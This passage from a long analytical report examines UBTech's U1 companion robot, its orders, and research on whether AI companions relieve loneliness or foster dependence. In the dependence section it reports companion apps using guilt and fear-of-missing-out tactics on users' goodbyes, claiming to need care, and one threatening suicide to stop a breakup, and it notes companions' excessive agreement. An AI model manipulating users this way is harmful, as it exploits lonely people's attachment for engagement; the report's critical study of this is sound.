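This explains the contradiction but makes it harder to believe UBTech's other statement, that it was serving customers in the order in which they booked. Boshi signed its agreement with UBTech on 15 July, six weeks after the first private customers paid their deposits on JD.com. Unless Boshi had placed an order long before it signed, UBTech was not serving everyone in order. UBTech may have meant that it kept a separate queue for each channel.

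It is unclear whether all of these robots had been sold. Under the agreement, Boshi offers U1s to wealthy customers both for sale and for rent, so Qi thinks it is more like a distributor than a buyer. Some of the robots may only be rented out for display, tours or trials. In a car showroom, a U1 works as a receptionist. That may be a good use for a robot with a friendly face and a short battery life, but the debate was about its use as a companion.

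The first large order that UBTech disclosed also came from a car dealer. On 11 November Yongda agreed to buy 400 Pros, which UBTech plans to deliver by the end of the year. At the list price they would cost 67.9 million yuan. Yongda will use them for product trials, sales promotion and customer service, according to National Business Daily's *机器人车模来了！* ("Robot car models are here!", 2026). It is unclear whether the June count already included any of the 400.

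This order would take up 20% to 27% of the U1s that UBTech expects to deliver in 2026, leaving 1,100 to 1,600 for all other buyers, including businesses. Even if all of those went to private homes, at most about 12% of the launch-day orders could have led to a robot in a home by the end of 2026.

If thousands of private customers had already paid in full, UBTech would have had to make many of them wait longer so that it could supply a dealer that ordered in November. It may have been willing to do that, because a dealer with showrooms in many cities can bring in more customers. But the deal would be easier to explain if well under 13,361 buyers had paid in full.

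Two days before the Yongda deal, UBTech announced a larger target with a subsidiary of China Telecom, one of the country's three main phone companies. They aim to get more than 100,000 devices into use over three years. 21st Century Business Herald reports that these include wheeled robots as well as lifelike ones. The phone company has not promised to buy 100,000 devices, but UBTech's shares still rose by about 18.8% over the next three trading days. The newspaper cautions that both deals depend on deliveries and actual consumer demand. It also quotes UBTech's Jiao Jichao as saying that humanoids will need at least another eight to ten years to enter homes.

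Orders from dealers are still some evidence of demand. Yongda is risking far more than 3,000 yuan, and its managers presumably believe that people will want to see, rent or buy the robots. But they could be wrong about what customers want. The robots might also pay for themselves by drawing people in to look at cars, even if nobody rented or bought one.

It also matters who the buyers are. In September Shao Tianlan, the founder of the robotics company Mech-Mind, accused some robot makers of inventing demand. He described a maker that sets up a data-collection centre with a local government, sells robots to the centre and counts the sales as revenue. The maker then pays a small fee for the data the robots record. It can therefore report sales even if the robots never do any useful work. Qi repeats the accusation as a problem for the industry and does not accuse UBTech of doing this with the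 U1. A household that spends 169,800 yuan of its own savings has no such arrangement with the maker, so home sales would be much stronger evidence of demand than the same number of sales to partners.

### What a deposit can prove

Even on a sceptical reading, the reservations are evidence of curiosity. If UBTech reported the count honestly, customers put down thousands of deposits for a kind of robot that hardly anyone had owned, without knowing the price and after seeing little more than films. The reservations also show that these customers were willing to risk a small sum, although the refund terms made the risk very small.

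The reservations are much weaker evidence that people will pay the full price. Bantang, the otome player who hesitated once she saw the price, is only one customer, but her reaction is to be expected when someone with a free option to buy has to pay more than 100,000 yuan.

A deposit also can't show whether a buyer will keep using the robot. A companion robot could sell well and still go unused within months. To find out, someone would have to ask owners after six months or a year how often they still talk to it, and compare the answers with how many have tried to sell theirs. Whether many second-hand U1s appear at half price would be better evidence of continued use than another count of orders.

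The orders also don't show whether the buyers are lonely. Qi suspects that the people really willing to pay are technology fans, robot hobbyists and the rich, who want to try something new or to be seen with it. He offers no survey to support this, and some of those buyers may be lonely too. But it would be a mistake to treat the 13,361 orders as a count of lonely people, particularly since some of the first robots went to car dealers.

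The number of reservations is almost no evidence of whether the public approves. China has roughly 1.1 billion adults, so even if each reservation came from a different person, only about one adult in 80,000 made one. The rest may be in favour, appalled or unaware that the robot exists. People who think the U1 is a disaster for human relationships have no way to register their opposition in the count.

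## Can a companion robot relieve loneliness?

UBTech presents the U1 as a way to help lonely people. AFP's launch report, published in the Jamaica Observer as *Chinese company UBTech launches hyper-real humanoid robots for lonely people* (2026), uses the phrase "antidote to loneliness".

Supporters of companion robots argue that some company is better than none, since many people in China live alone, their children have often moved far away and there are too few care workers. Liu Wei, Dong Yue and Li Chunqing (2024) make roughly this case in *机器人并不“冰冷”*, a review of research on people's emotional ties to robots. They expect social robots to become an important supplement for people who lack family, friends or pets. The Xiaohongshu user who wanted a companion that would never leave her made a more personal version of the same argument.

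### How many people live alone?

Estimates of how many people live alone in China vary a lot. Beijing Review's *Solo living is becoming a common phenomenon in China* gave 77 million adults and expected 92 million by 2021. UBTech's figure of 90 million may come from that projection. Xie, the Zhejiang Daily reporter, used 127 million one-person households. A forecast by the property firm Beike's research institute, repeated by China Daily, predicts that 150 to 200 million people will live alone by 2030.

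The official figures are also inconsistent. The 2020 census counted 125 million one-person households, or 25.4% of the total, but China Daily reports that the statistics bureau's share for 2022 was only 16.8%. It is very unlikely that a third of the people living alone moved in with someone within two years, so most of the drop probably comes from a change in how the bureau counted.

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) reports 514.65 million family households, averaging 2.52 people, but doesn't give the number of one-person households. If their share in 2025 was between the two earlier shares, China had between 86 and 131 million of them. UBTech's and Xie's figures both fall within that range, near opposite ends.

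China had 323.38 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, or 23% of the population, according to 民政部、全国老龄办's *2025年度国家老龄事业发展公报*, the government's annual bulletin on ageing. UBTech's launch release mentioned 118 million older people whose children have left home, but most of them do not live alone. *Does living alone reshape healthcare use?* puts the number of households in which an older person lived alone at 37.29 million in 2020. If UBTech's figure dates from about then, roughly two in three of these parents live with somebody, presumably a spouse in most cases.

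Supporters are right that families are spread out and care workers are scarce. The 2025 survey found 357.88 million people, a quarter of the population, living away from the place where the state registers their household. The bulletin lists 1.395 million care workers, or one for every 232 people aged 60 or over, but this ratio overstates the shortage because most people in their sixties need no care. The U1 can't lift, wash or feed anyone, so at best it could take over the talking part of a carer's job.

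The number of marriages, the other statistic commentators often mention, has fallen less steadily than they usually suggest. It rose by 10.8% in 2025, to 6.765 million, according to Global Times' *China records 6.77 million marriage registrations* (2026). A rule change in May 2025 that let couples register anywhere in the country may have helped. The number fell again in 2026. Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* gives 4.65 million for January to September, with the third quarter 15% below the year before.

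### Alone or lonely?

None of these figures measures loneliness. China Daily describes young and middle-aged people who choose to live alone and enjoy it. The counts also leave out people who live with others but are lonely.

*Living arrangements and associations with well-being among older adults in China* cites research in which older people living alone had a higher risk of mental illness than those living with a partner. This correlation doesn't show that living alone causes mental illness, since the death of a spouse, for example, could lead to both.

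A recent national figure for loneliness would be the most useful number for UBTech's argument, but neither the ageing bulletin nor the population survey has one. Liu Wei and colleagues cite a study in which Yan Zhimin and others describe China's older people as "increasingly lonely" in the title, but it dates from 2014.

The supporters' case depends much less on the exact number of lonely people than on whether a robot would help them. If only one in twenty of UBTech's 90 million were lonely, that would still be 4.5 million people, and something that helped them would be worth having.

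### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The best-known experiments are about AI companions without a body. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned 601 online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a US-based marketplace, to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Participants rated their loneliness before and after.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size |
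|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Chatting with a human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The effect size, which researchers call *d*, is the change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. An effect of 0.25 means the average person after the chat was less lonely than about 60% of people had been before it.

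The AI companion did about as well as a person, but that person was another online worker whom the participant had never met. An old friend might have done much better. "Doing nothing" was also an unusually hard condition, because participants had to sit alone with their thoughts, without a phone or even a pet. Lonely people are more likely to spend an evening watching something, so YouTube is the more useful comparison.

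Loneliness fell by 3.7 points more in the AI group than in the YouTube group. The test statistics in the paper imply a standard error of about 2.4 points for that gap, so chance could easily have produced it. The gap between the AI group and the group that did nothing was 11.7 points, which is far too large to be due to chance. On this measure, the experiment shows that an AI companion is better than doing nothing, but not that it is better than YouTube.

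The sample has problems too. Just over half of the recruits failed a check that they understood the questions, although the results held when the researchers included those who had failed the check's one confusing item. The researchers also did not select participants for loneliness.

Some details count in the U1's favour. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3 in April 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. People also felt better after the chat than they had predicted, so those who dismiss AI companions without trying one may be too pessimistic.

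In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very basic bot. Feeling heard explained the fall in loneliness better than the program's conversational skill did. If feeling heard accounts for most of the relief, a customer might get most of the benefit from the phone app, without the robot's silicone body.

### A month or a year later

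A person can feel less lonely after every conversation with a companion and still be just as lonely a month later. Suppose someone's loneliness score drops from 50 to 43 after a conversation each evening, but is back at 50 by the next evening throughout the month. That temporary relief is still useful, as a painkiller is to a person with a bad back, but UBTech's talk of a companion that gets better over months suggests a more lasting change.

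In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues followed people for a week and found that the AI companion consistently reduced their loneliness. A week is short enough that novelty could have affected the result. They mention earlier research in which people found a less capable chatbot more predictable and less enjoyable over time.

A longer trial was less encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Compared with the games, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Word games are also a fairer comparison than doing nothing, because both groups had a new daily task.

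The trial is decent evidence against a large benefit after three weeks, but weak evidence against a small one. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect an effect of 0.4 about four times in five, but an effect of 0.25 only about two times in five.

People who wanted to connect socially tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people. A hyper-realistic humanoid might strengthen that tendency. But the study relied on participants' own reports and did not assign anyone to see the chatbot as human, so it cannot show that seeing it that way caused the larger effect.

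The longest study's results conflict with UBTech's marketing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted lower well-being, and less interaction with people appeared to explain the link.

The study was not a trial, so users decided how much to chat. Someone who has lost touch with friends may turn to an AI companion and also feel worse, without the AI having caused either. Nearly two in three participants had also dropped out by the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers. I would not conclude from this study that AI companions make people unhappy, but a good result after 15 minutes doesn't show how users will feel over the following year.

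### Robot pets and talking robots

Physical robots have been studied for longer, mostly with older people. *Wired for companionship*, a meta-analysis, pools the results of 19 studies of social robots and older adults. The average effect was −0.59, where a minus sign means less loneliness. That is more than twice the size of the effect in the chatbot experiment.

Only eight of the 19 studies had a control group. Without one, researchers can't tell the robot's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. For example, people who join a study when they are especially lonely often feel somewhat better a month later.

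The studies with control groups showed a larger effect, at −0.88, so missing control groups don't explain the good average. The paper gives the margin of error as −1.71 to 0.042, which includes no effect at all, but its p-value of .042 implies that there was one. The range would be symmetrical around −0.88 if it ended near −0.04, so a minus sign is probably missing. Even with that correction, the true average could be anything from huge to almost nothing.

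The results of the controlled studies also conflict. If the variation reported in the paper is right, robots would make people lonelier in nearly one in five settings. The average effect is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which kind of setting their home is.

The type of robot may explain some of the disagreement. *Digital bridges to social connection*, another meta-analysis, found four studies that compared a robot with no treatment:

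- Two tested robot pets, a cat and a seal, with older people in long-term care. The average effect was −1.17, which is very large.
- Two tested robots that hold conversations, one in long-term care and the other with younger people who had mental health problems. The average effect was −0.08, which is practically zero.

One of the robot pet studies still found a benefit after four months, while a study of a conversational robot did not. These results are unfavorable for UBTech because the U1 is mainly a conversational robot. But there are only two studies of each type, and their margins of error overlap, so the difference between robot pets and conversational robots could be chance. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier reviews that found no significant benefit from robot pets.

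Staff attention may also account for much of the improvement seen in care homes, especially among residents who get few visitors. Someone has to bring the robot seal to the resident and explain it, and may stay while the resident strokes it. Studies that compare the robot with no treatment can't separate its effect from the effect of this attention. Giving the comparison group a soft toy and the same number of staff visits could do so.

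*Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a four-week home trial with 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. The researchers randomly assigned them to a robot group or a control group. The robot, BOCCO emo, reminded people of daily tasks and let them talk with human operators or relatives. Any benefit would therefore come partly from contact with people, whereas the U1 is supposed to provide company when no person is there.

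Liu Wei and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on emotional relationships with robots relied mainly on foreign samples and that Chinese studies were extremely scarce. They also noted that most work on the harms discussed the ethics rather than measuring the harms.

### How much of this applies to the U1?

There seems to be no published trial of the U1, and there has not been time for a long one. The first deliveries went to businesses, on 16 September at the earliest, so a trial in private homes could have run for at most eleven weeks by early December.

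The robots in the studies were very different from the U1. *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, for instance, is an interview study of LOVOT, a small robot that Liu Wei and colleagues compare to a penguin. Owners are meant to look after a robot pet, and nobody expects it to understand a story about a difficult boss. The U1 looks like an adult and is supposed to understand, so its mistakes may be more disappointing. But its warm body and hugs might give some of the comfort that people get from stroking a robot seal, though nobody has measured either effect.

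*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* lists three earlier randomised trials on robots and loneliness, all in care facilities, but about 95% of older people in China lived in their own homes in 2020. At home there are no staff to charge the robot or encourage its owner to use it, and the U1, which weighs 35 kilograms and can't walk, is hard for a frail person to move. Most of the robot research doesn't cover younger owners such as Bantang.

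The technology in the older studies was also worse. *Efficacy of relational agents for loneliness across age groups* (Sha, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) covers studies up to September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Conversational robots from that period could probably do little of what the U1's language model can, so the near-zero result for talking robots may be too pessimistic. The 21-day trial suggests that fluent conversation alone may not be enough, but it didn't involve a physical robot.

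UBTech could test whether the U1 relieves loneliness at fairly low cost. Because its AI companion also runs in a phone app, the company could give some lonely people a U1, others only the app, and a third group regular calls from a person, then compare how lonely each group is after six months. The difference between the robot and app groups would show what the robot's body adds.

With 45 people in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.59, the size found in the meta-analysis. Forty-five Pros, about a ninth of the number Yongda ordered for its car showrooms, would cost 7.6 million yuan at list price. Detecting an effect of 0.25 would take about 250 people in each group, and 250 Pros would cost about 42 million yuan.

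### What else could the money buy?

People have already tested much cheaper ways of reducing loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme that reduced loneliness by having trained callers phone people for about ten minutes each time, two to five times a week, depending on how often each person wanted a call.

Suppose a caller costs 100 yuan an hour, including training and organisation, so that a ten-minute call costs about 17 yuan. The 169,800 yuan price of a U1 Pro would then pay for a call to a lonely person every weekday for roughly 39 years. If calls cost five times as much, the money would still last nearly eight years, and the U1 would also need electricity and repairs during that time.

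The calls depend on people willing to make them, and ten minutes a day leaves many hours when nobody is there. An AI companion on a phone is available during those hours, even at night, and most such apps offer basic conversation for free. It is the U1's closest competitor because it costs almost nothing and has been tested in more experiments.

A robot can also put people in touch with each other. Liu Wei and colleagues describe a 2018 study of Fribo, a robot without a silicone face that lets adults who live alone share household sounds with their friends. Hearing these sounds made users feel that someone was around. In a four-week field test with interviews, users also had more contact with people in real life and felt less lonely. The test can't show how large or lasting the benefit was.

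De Freitas and colleagues report that earlier reviews also found larger reductions in loneliness after good one-to-one contact with another person, especially when it came with support and training in how to think about social situations. Lonely people may, for example, expect rejection and so avoid others. A companion that always agrees with its owner seems badly suited to correcting that, though a well-designed one could perhaps help someone practise.

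The argument that a robot is better than nothing is most convincing for someone who has nothing else, such as a housebound person with no family nearby and no visitor or caller available. Even a few points of relief each evening could matter a great deal to that person. But few people in that position can afford the Lite at 119,800 yuan, let alone the Pro. If a local government or a charity paid instead, it would have to choose between buying one robot and funding years of phone calls, and so far there is evidence only for the calls.

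## Could users become emotionally dependent on it?

If a companion makes a lonely evening easier, its owner has a good reason to go back to it the next evening. Critics fear that some owners will become unable to cope without it. Nobody seems to have studied this in U1 owners. Research on chatbots suggests that a minority of users show early signs of dependence, but how often the chatbot causes those signs is much less clear.

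### Attachment, heavy use and dependence

A person can be attached to an AI companion, or use it a lot, without needing it, though people arguing about these companions often treat any strong bond as an addiction.

- Attachment means caring about one particular companion. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, describe a user who had talked to the same AI for nearly three years and felt that a copy with its memories and character might not be the same companion.
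- Heavy use means spending a lot of time with a companion. For Ge and Hu's *Gamifying intimacy* (2025), one of the researchers talked to characters on the Chinese app Xingye for at least two hours a day over nine months, because that was the research.
- Harmful dependence means needing the companion to cope, at a cost to the rest of one's life. To take an invented case, a man might lie awake until his companion has calmed him down, panic when the app is offline and keep failing to cut back.

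Researchers mostly measure dependence by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared answers to such statements with young adults' own views of whether they were dependent. For a statement about always needing chatbots to be available, the median answer on a 5-point scale was 2.5 among people who called themselves dependent and 1 among the rest. The statement separates the two groups, but about half of those who felt dependent disagreed with it. Hours of use were also a poor guide to whether people felt dependent.

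Researchers can also look for signs of attachment in people's behaviour. In a month-long trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), participants could choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. They also reported more sadness when conversations ended, at 65.6 on a 100-point scale, compared with 35.9 for those who skipped the goodbye. But some may have said goodbye out of politeness, and even if a goodbye shows attachment, it doesn't show that the attachment is harmful.

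### How a companion could become hard to give up

Explanations of emotional dependence usually start with a companion's constant availability. It doesn't sleep, go to work or need time to cool off after an argument. Wang and Dehnert (2026) call this "on-demand intimacy", meaning immediate and frictionless emotional company. 家姻心理's *一场“完美爱情”游戏？* (2026), an essay by a Chinese psychology account, compares it to ordering a takeaway or a taxi. The essay adds that users can control the companion's looks, character and role in their lives, which they can't do with a friend.

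Agreement then makes each conversation feel safe. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi.AI, told Axios for *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) that excessive agreement is still the hardest problem in companion AI, because models affirm whatever a user tells them. However, a woman with an AI husband told Axios that he is generally agreeable but sometimes tells her no.

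Memory should make a companion harder to replace, since a user who switches has to explain their whole life again. In the best test of this so far, Kirk and colleagues let some participants' AI see earlier chats and hid them from the others' AI. People clearly noticed the difference, but it had almost no effect on how attached they became. A month of short chats doesn't give an AI much to remember, so memory may still matter after several years.

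Some apps also reward people for coming back. Xingye's users earn affection points by chatting regularly, and the points unlock new storylines or changes to a character's appearance. Users can also draw cards for random prizes, as in many mobile games. Ge and Hu call this the "gamification of intimacy". They argue that progress depends on regular use rather than skill, so users may see a missed day as a personal failure. Because they studied their own experience, their paper is good evidence of how the app works but weak evidence of how it affects other people.

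Other companions make it awkward to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with guilt, fear of missing out or similar tactics. These tactics increased engagement. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had had an AI partner when they were 18 to 25, some of them recruited on Xiaohongshu. Their companions coaxed them into talking longer and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Interviews with 16 volunteers can't show how common this behavior is, but a company could at least check that its product never does it.

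The last step is relief, which encourages the user to return. Someone has a bad day, tells the companion about it and feels better, so on the next bad day they do the same. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that, in users' accounts, dependence tended to appear after people had shared their problems and received support. The relief could be mixed with sadness, as it was for one participant who felt really sad to be venting to an AI because it seemed there was nobody else.

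Emotional dependence is plausible, but a 21-day trial that compared an AI companion with word games gives some reason for doubt. At a follow-up four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Part of what looks like emotional dependence may simply be a daily routine, or no stronger than one.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial to measure dependence. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked 981 adults to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

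Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined three forms of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) with three kinds of topic. Some participants got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how history shaped modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

Dependence was low overall, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. For the same amount of daily use, people who talked to either voice ended up less dependent than people who typed, which is mildly reassuring about a robot that speaks. But the benefits of voice faded with longer daily use. People assigned personal topics also ended up less dependent than those who chose their own.

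Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison between voice and text, because the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. After the adjustment, the comparison is no longer fully randomized.

Critics of AI companions are most likely to quote the trial's result about people who used the chatbot more. The table shows how longer daily use was linked to each final score, after adjusting for the person's starting score.

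| Measure | Scale | Link with longer daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Lonelier (0.03) |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | Less social (−0.05) |
| Emotional dependence (distress when apart, feeling a need for the chatbot) | 1 to 5 | More dependent (0.10) |
| Problematic use (compulsive use that does harm) | 1 to 5 | More problematic (0.04) |

The trial can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely and dependent, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but let participants choose how many minutes to spend beyond the daily five. A woman who splits up with her boyfriend in the second week might start talking to ChatGPT for 25 minutes a day and also end the month lonelier, but she might have been just as lonely without it. Adjusting for her score at the start doesn't help, because the breakup came later.

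To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour. Fang and colleagues also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they point out that even the small average fall in loneliness could be due to holidays or the season.

### More wanting, less liking

Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by varying the AI's behaviour. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

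At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Psychologists also see this pattern of wanting something more while liking it less in addictions such as gambling. A month with the warm versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

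People became most attached to a moderately warm AI and less attached to one that was too intense. A maker that wants owners to become dependent would therefore not need to build an extremely devoted robot.

About 23% of participants showed a worrying pattern of wanting the AI more but liking it less, though that doesn't mean AI made 23% of people dependent. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more will show the pattern. Their figures imply rates of roughly 25% with a warm AI and 21% with a cold one, so most people who showed it would probably have done so with a cold AI too. For a warm AI combined with emotional topics, which is closer to a real companion, the estimate is one extra person in every 11. The pattern was measured after four weeks and is an early sign of dependence rather than a diagnosis.

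For older people in China, the best evidence is *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. Among 168 people who used AI for company, each extra point of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness. How often they used the AI had no clear link with loneliness. Dependence may make people lonelier, or lonely people may become dependent more quickly. Either way, the results suggest that emotional dependence is more of a concern than how often people chat with the AI.

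*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that those who felt more supported by chatbots were later more anxious about social situations. But they also became less lonely over one of the two intervals between surveys.

There is also some evidence that people can stop. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey for *Living with AI Companions*, 108 (about a quarter) no longer used chatbots at all, though they had been active users when first surveyed about a year earlier. Because many participants dropped out of the study, the true share could be higher or lower.

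### What the U1 adds and what limits it

The U1 has several of the features that might create dependence. It stores memories of its conversations, and its emotional model develops with use, so each owner gets a slightly different character. Mehrotra (2026), in *China's UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots*, adds that it is supposed to learn people's routines. The robot can also speak first, whereas many chatbots wait for the user. UBTech does not appear to have announced anything like Xingye's affection points or card draws. The price might have a similar effect, though, because owners who have spent so much have a strong reason to keep using the robot.

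The short battery life that people mocked at the launch may not prevent dependence. An owner could become thoroughly dependent on a robot that talks for an hour every evening and charges for the rest of the day. Even a two-hour charge lasts more than four times as long as the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial talked on an average day.

The robot's fixed place in the home is a better limit on dependence, at least for the Lite and the Pro. Neither can follow its owner into another room, and hardly anyone will take one to work, so owners will spend long periods without it. UBTech's phone app could fill those gaps. If the app shares the robot's memory and character, the owner can talk to the same companion anywhere and still come home to its warm body. An owner who uses both is therefore probably at greater risk of dependence than one who uses only the robot.

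### Should the robot tell its owner to call home?

On 5 July, five days after the launch, the Beijing News published Guo Baozhe's *机器人伴侣，也要“防沉迷”* ("Robot companions also need to prevent addiction", 2026). Guo, of Nantong Institute of Technology, begins with a comic sketch about a grandmother who treats a robot as a little girl, combing its hair, telling it stories about the past and laying a place for it at the table. Her three children live far away, and their video calls feel like reports to the boss.

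Guo thinks the robot gives people an easy outlet for their feelings when family members are far away or too busy, but he worries that its kindness is calculated. It is always patient and never loses its temper, whereas a parent nags out of concern and a partner may go silent because they are hurt. He compares perfect company to a camera's beauty filter. People who live with it for long enough may get a false idea of real relationships.

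He gives two signs that this has begun. Primary school teachers find that pupils prefer to tell secrets to software, because it won't laugh at them or tell their parents. Some old people complain that talking to software is more pleasant than talking to their children. He writes that family bonds loosen when such conversations take time from the family.

Guo wants robots to supplement people, not replace them, and he proposes an emotional version of the screen-time controls on phones. It would have three parts:

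- a daily limit on how long a person can interact with the robot
- some protected occasions for contact with real people
- reminders in conversation that the robot is a machine and that the owner should call their family

He also wants society to teach children to tell a program's kindness from a mother's love, and to help old people tell a machine's reply from their own children's concern. He concludes that no technology can reproduce the smell of a mother's porridge or the glass of warm water a partner brings after a quarrel.

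This evidence is thin, since it consists of a comedy sketch and some unnamed teachers and pensioners. We also can't learn much about the U1 from the pupils, because only adults may buy it. But Guo's main worry about expectations is reasonable, and his reminder would be very easy to try.

One reply is that adults may choose their own comforts. A widower may watch as much television as he likes without having to prove that it is good for him. Some Xiaohongshu users in Yuan and colleagues' study made this argument about AI. One wrote that protective measures shouldn't simply take away access or choice, because that can undermine the protection they promise. The argument is strongest for people who know what they are getting, and weaker when a companion pressures its user to stay, as some did in Chen and Hiniker's study.

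Depending on a companion robot differs from depending on a pet or partner, which is usually considered normal. A woman who lives alone may be distraught when her dog dies, but the dog gets her out of the house and doesn't belong to a company that earns more if she can't do without it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues points to another difference. In a good human relationship, attachment usually deepens as two people understand each other better, but in the trial, sadness at parting grew while people's sense that the AI understood them declined.

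The most serious objection to limits is that they could hurt people who have nobody else. Another user in Yuan and colleagues' study wrote that people may turn to AI because other support isn't available, so removing it can leave them with even less. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between using AI companions and well-being was strongest among very lonely people. If they benefit most, a daily limit would hurt them most. A reminder to call the family could also be cruel to someone who has lost a child, and UBTech's customers may well include such people.

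A hard daily limit for adults therefore looks like a poor idea. The Chinese study of older users found that loneliness was associated with dependence but not with frequency of use, so a timer would stop some people who aren't dependent and miss others who are. A limit of two hours or more would also hardly affect use of the U1, because its battery may be flat by then. Reminders are easier to defend, particularly if owners can choose whom the robot suggests calling. Users may not mind them much, since some of the AI companion users Yuan and colleagues studied proposed time reminders as an alternative to losing their companions. Letting owners set their own limits would help those who want to cut back without restricting the others.

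### When the companion disappears

For a user attached to a companion, losing it may be a more immediate danger than using it too much. This kind of loss happened on a large scale in China in the summer of 2026. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao removed its user-made characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen did the same by 15 July, the day the Interim Measures took effect. Other services, including Xingye, kept running. Yuan and colleagues don't claim that the rules forced any of the removals.

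An analysis of 89 Xiaohongshu posts about the changes, with more than 3,000 comments and replies, found that many users tried to move their companions to another service by copying over the character description and old conversations. For some, this worked and conversation flowed as naturally as before. Others found that the new version had forgotten their shared past or referred to things that had never happened. One person said the move felt like losing a lover for a second time. People who post about such a loss are probably among the most upset, so the posts don't show how the average user felt.

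A U1 owner could lose their companion in at least three ways. The mildest is a software change. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed its romantic features. The app still worked, but some users decided that their companion was no longer the same one. If UBTech replaced the U1's language model with a better one, most owners might be pleased, but the most attached might feel that their robot had become a stranger.

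UBTech could also stop supporting the robot, which is plausible because the company still loses money. Moxie, a small social robot for children, caused considerable distress when its maker discontinued it. The U1's emotional model reportedly runs on a chip inside the robot and might keep working, but anything that runs on UBTech's servers would stop. The owner could be left with a robot that still smiles and reacts but says much less. The Interim Measures require companies to give notice before ending a service, but set no minimum notice period.

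Finally, the robot might break. UBTech could in principle put the same character into a new body if it has a copy of the old robot's memories. If the memories are stored only in the robot, encrypted, which would be better for the owner's privacy, a single fault could erase them for good.

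## Would companion robots weaken relationships between people?

Someone could depend heavily on a robot and still see friends every week, so emotional dependence alone doesn't show that companion robots weaken relationships between people. Critics who expect harm argue that robots take up time people would otherwise spend together, and that people who get used to robots become less skilled at relationships. Either argument could be right without the other. A man who talks to a robot only while his wife works night shifts takes no time away from her, but he may still get used to a partner who never argues.

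Nobody appears to have tested either argument on U1 owners. Most of the evidence comes from chat programs, and much of it from Americans.

### Hours that would have gone to people

The first argument is about displacement, meaning time or effort given to a machine that would otherwise have gone to people. It needs four things to be true:

1. The owner spends a lot of time with the robot.
2. A good part of that time would otherwise have gone to people.
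3. The owner doesn't make up for the lost contact in some other way.
4. The lost contact mattered to the relationship.

Most users of AI companions don't seem to spend very long with them. In MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, a survey of 404 regular users, 15% logged on every day and 42% a few times a week. More than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. Someone who logs on three times a week for less than an hour probably won't lose many friends as a result. U1 owners might talk to the robot for longer, since it can start conversations and they have paid a lot for it.

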